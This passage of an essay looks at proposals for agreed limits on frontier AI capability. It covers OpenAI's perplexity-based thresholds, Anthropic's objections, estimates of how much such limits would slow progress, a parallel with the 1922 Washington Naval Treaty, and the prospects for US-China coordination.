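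The other step was OpenAI's November 30 proposal that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman argue that labs need common rules so that cautious ones are not left behind. Constantin notes that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

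OpenAI suggests setting the limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among eight equally likely options, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its own scores, although its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for publishing them anyway. In Armstrong's model, such openness can make a race worse, but it is hard to see how labs could agree on a limit without it.

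Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) offered to work on shared measures. He called perplexity an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. One is that perplexity does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training, so a lab that had reached its limit could still use reinforcement learning to improve its models.

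Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's index rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the pace of progress. The frontier would then gain about 7 points a year, the same pace as in the example of a bust. An independent Chinese developer that stayed outside the agreement could catch up in about 14 months, so the leading labs would need China to join fairly soon.

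A bust could make limits easier to accept. A lab that cannot afford to train a larger model gives up little by promising not to, and a negotiation among three developers is simpler than one among six. Financial pressure helped produce the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships. The First World War had left Britain deep in debt, and all five countries faced the cost of a new naval race. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build those instead, much as labs under a perplexity limit might turn to reinforcement learning. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. An agreement that developers sign because they are short of money might likewise last only until investors return.

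A bust would also remove some of the people asking for an agreement. Amodei and Altman have each called for shared limits, and they lead the two labs that depend most on investors. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can check whether a lab keeps its promises. A successor might end that arrangement.

Agreement between the United States and China is harder to predict. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips, which amounts to asking China to accept second place. The Chinese government might be more interested in limits if the two sides were roughly equal. But if Chinese labs were gaining quickly, it would have a reason to wait until they were ahead, and American officials would be reluctant to accept limits when they were about to lose their lead. The best time to negotiate may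 therefore be before a bust, while the United States still has a lead to bargain with and its labs can slow down without falling behind.
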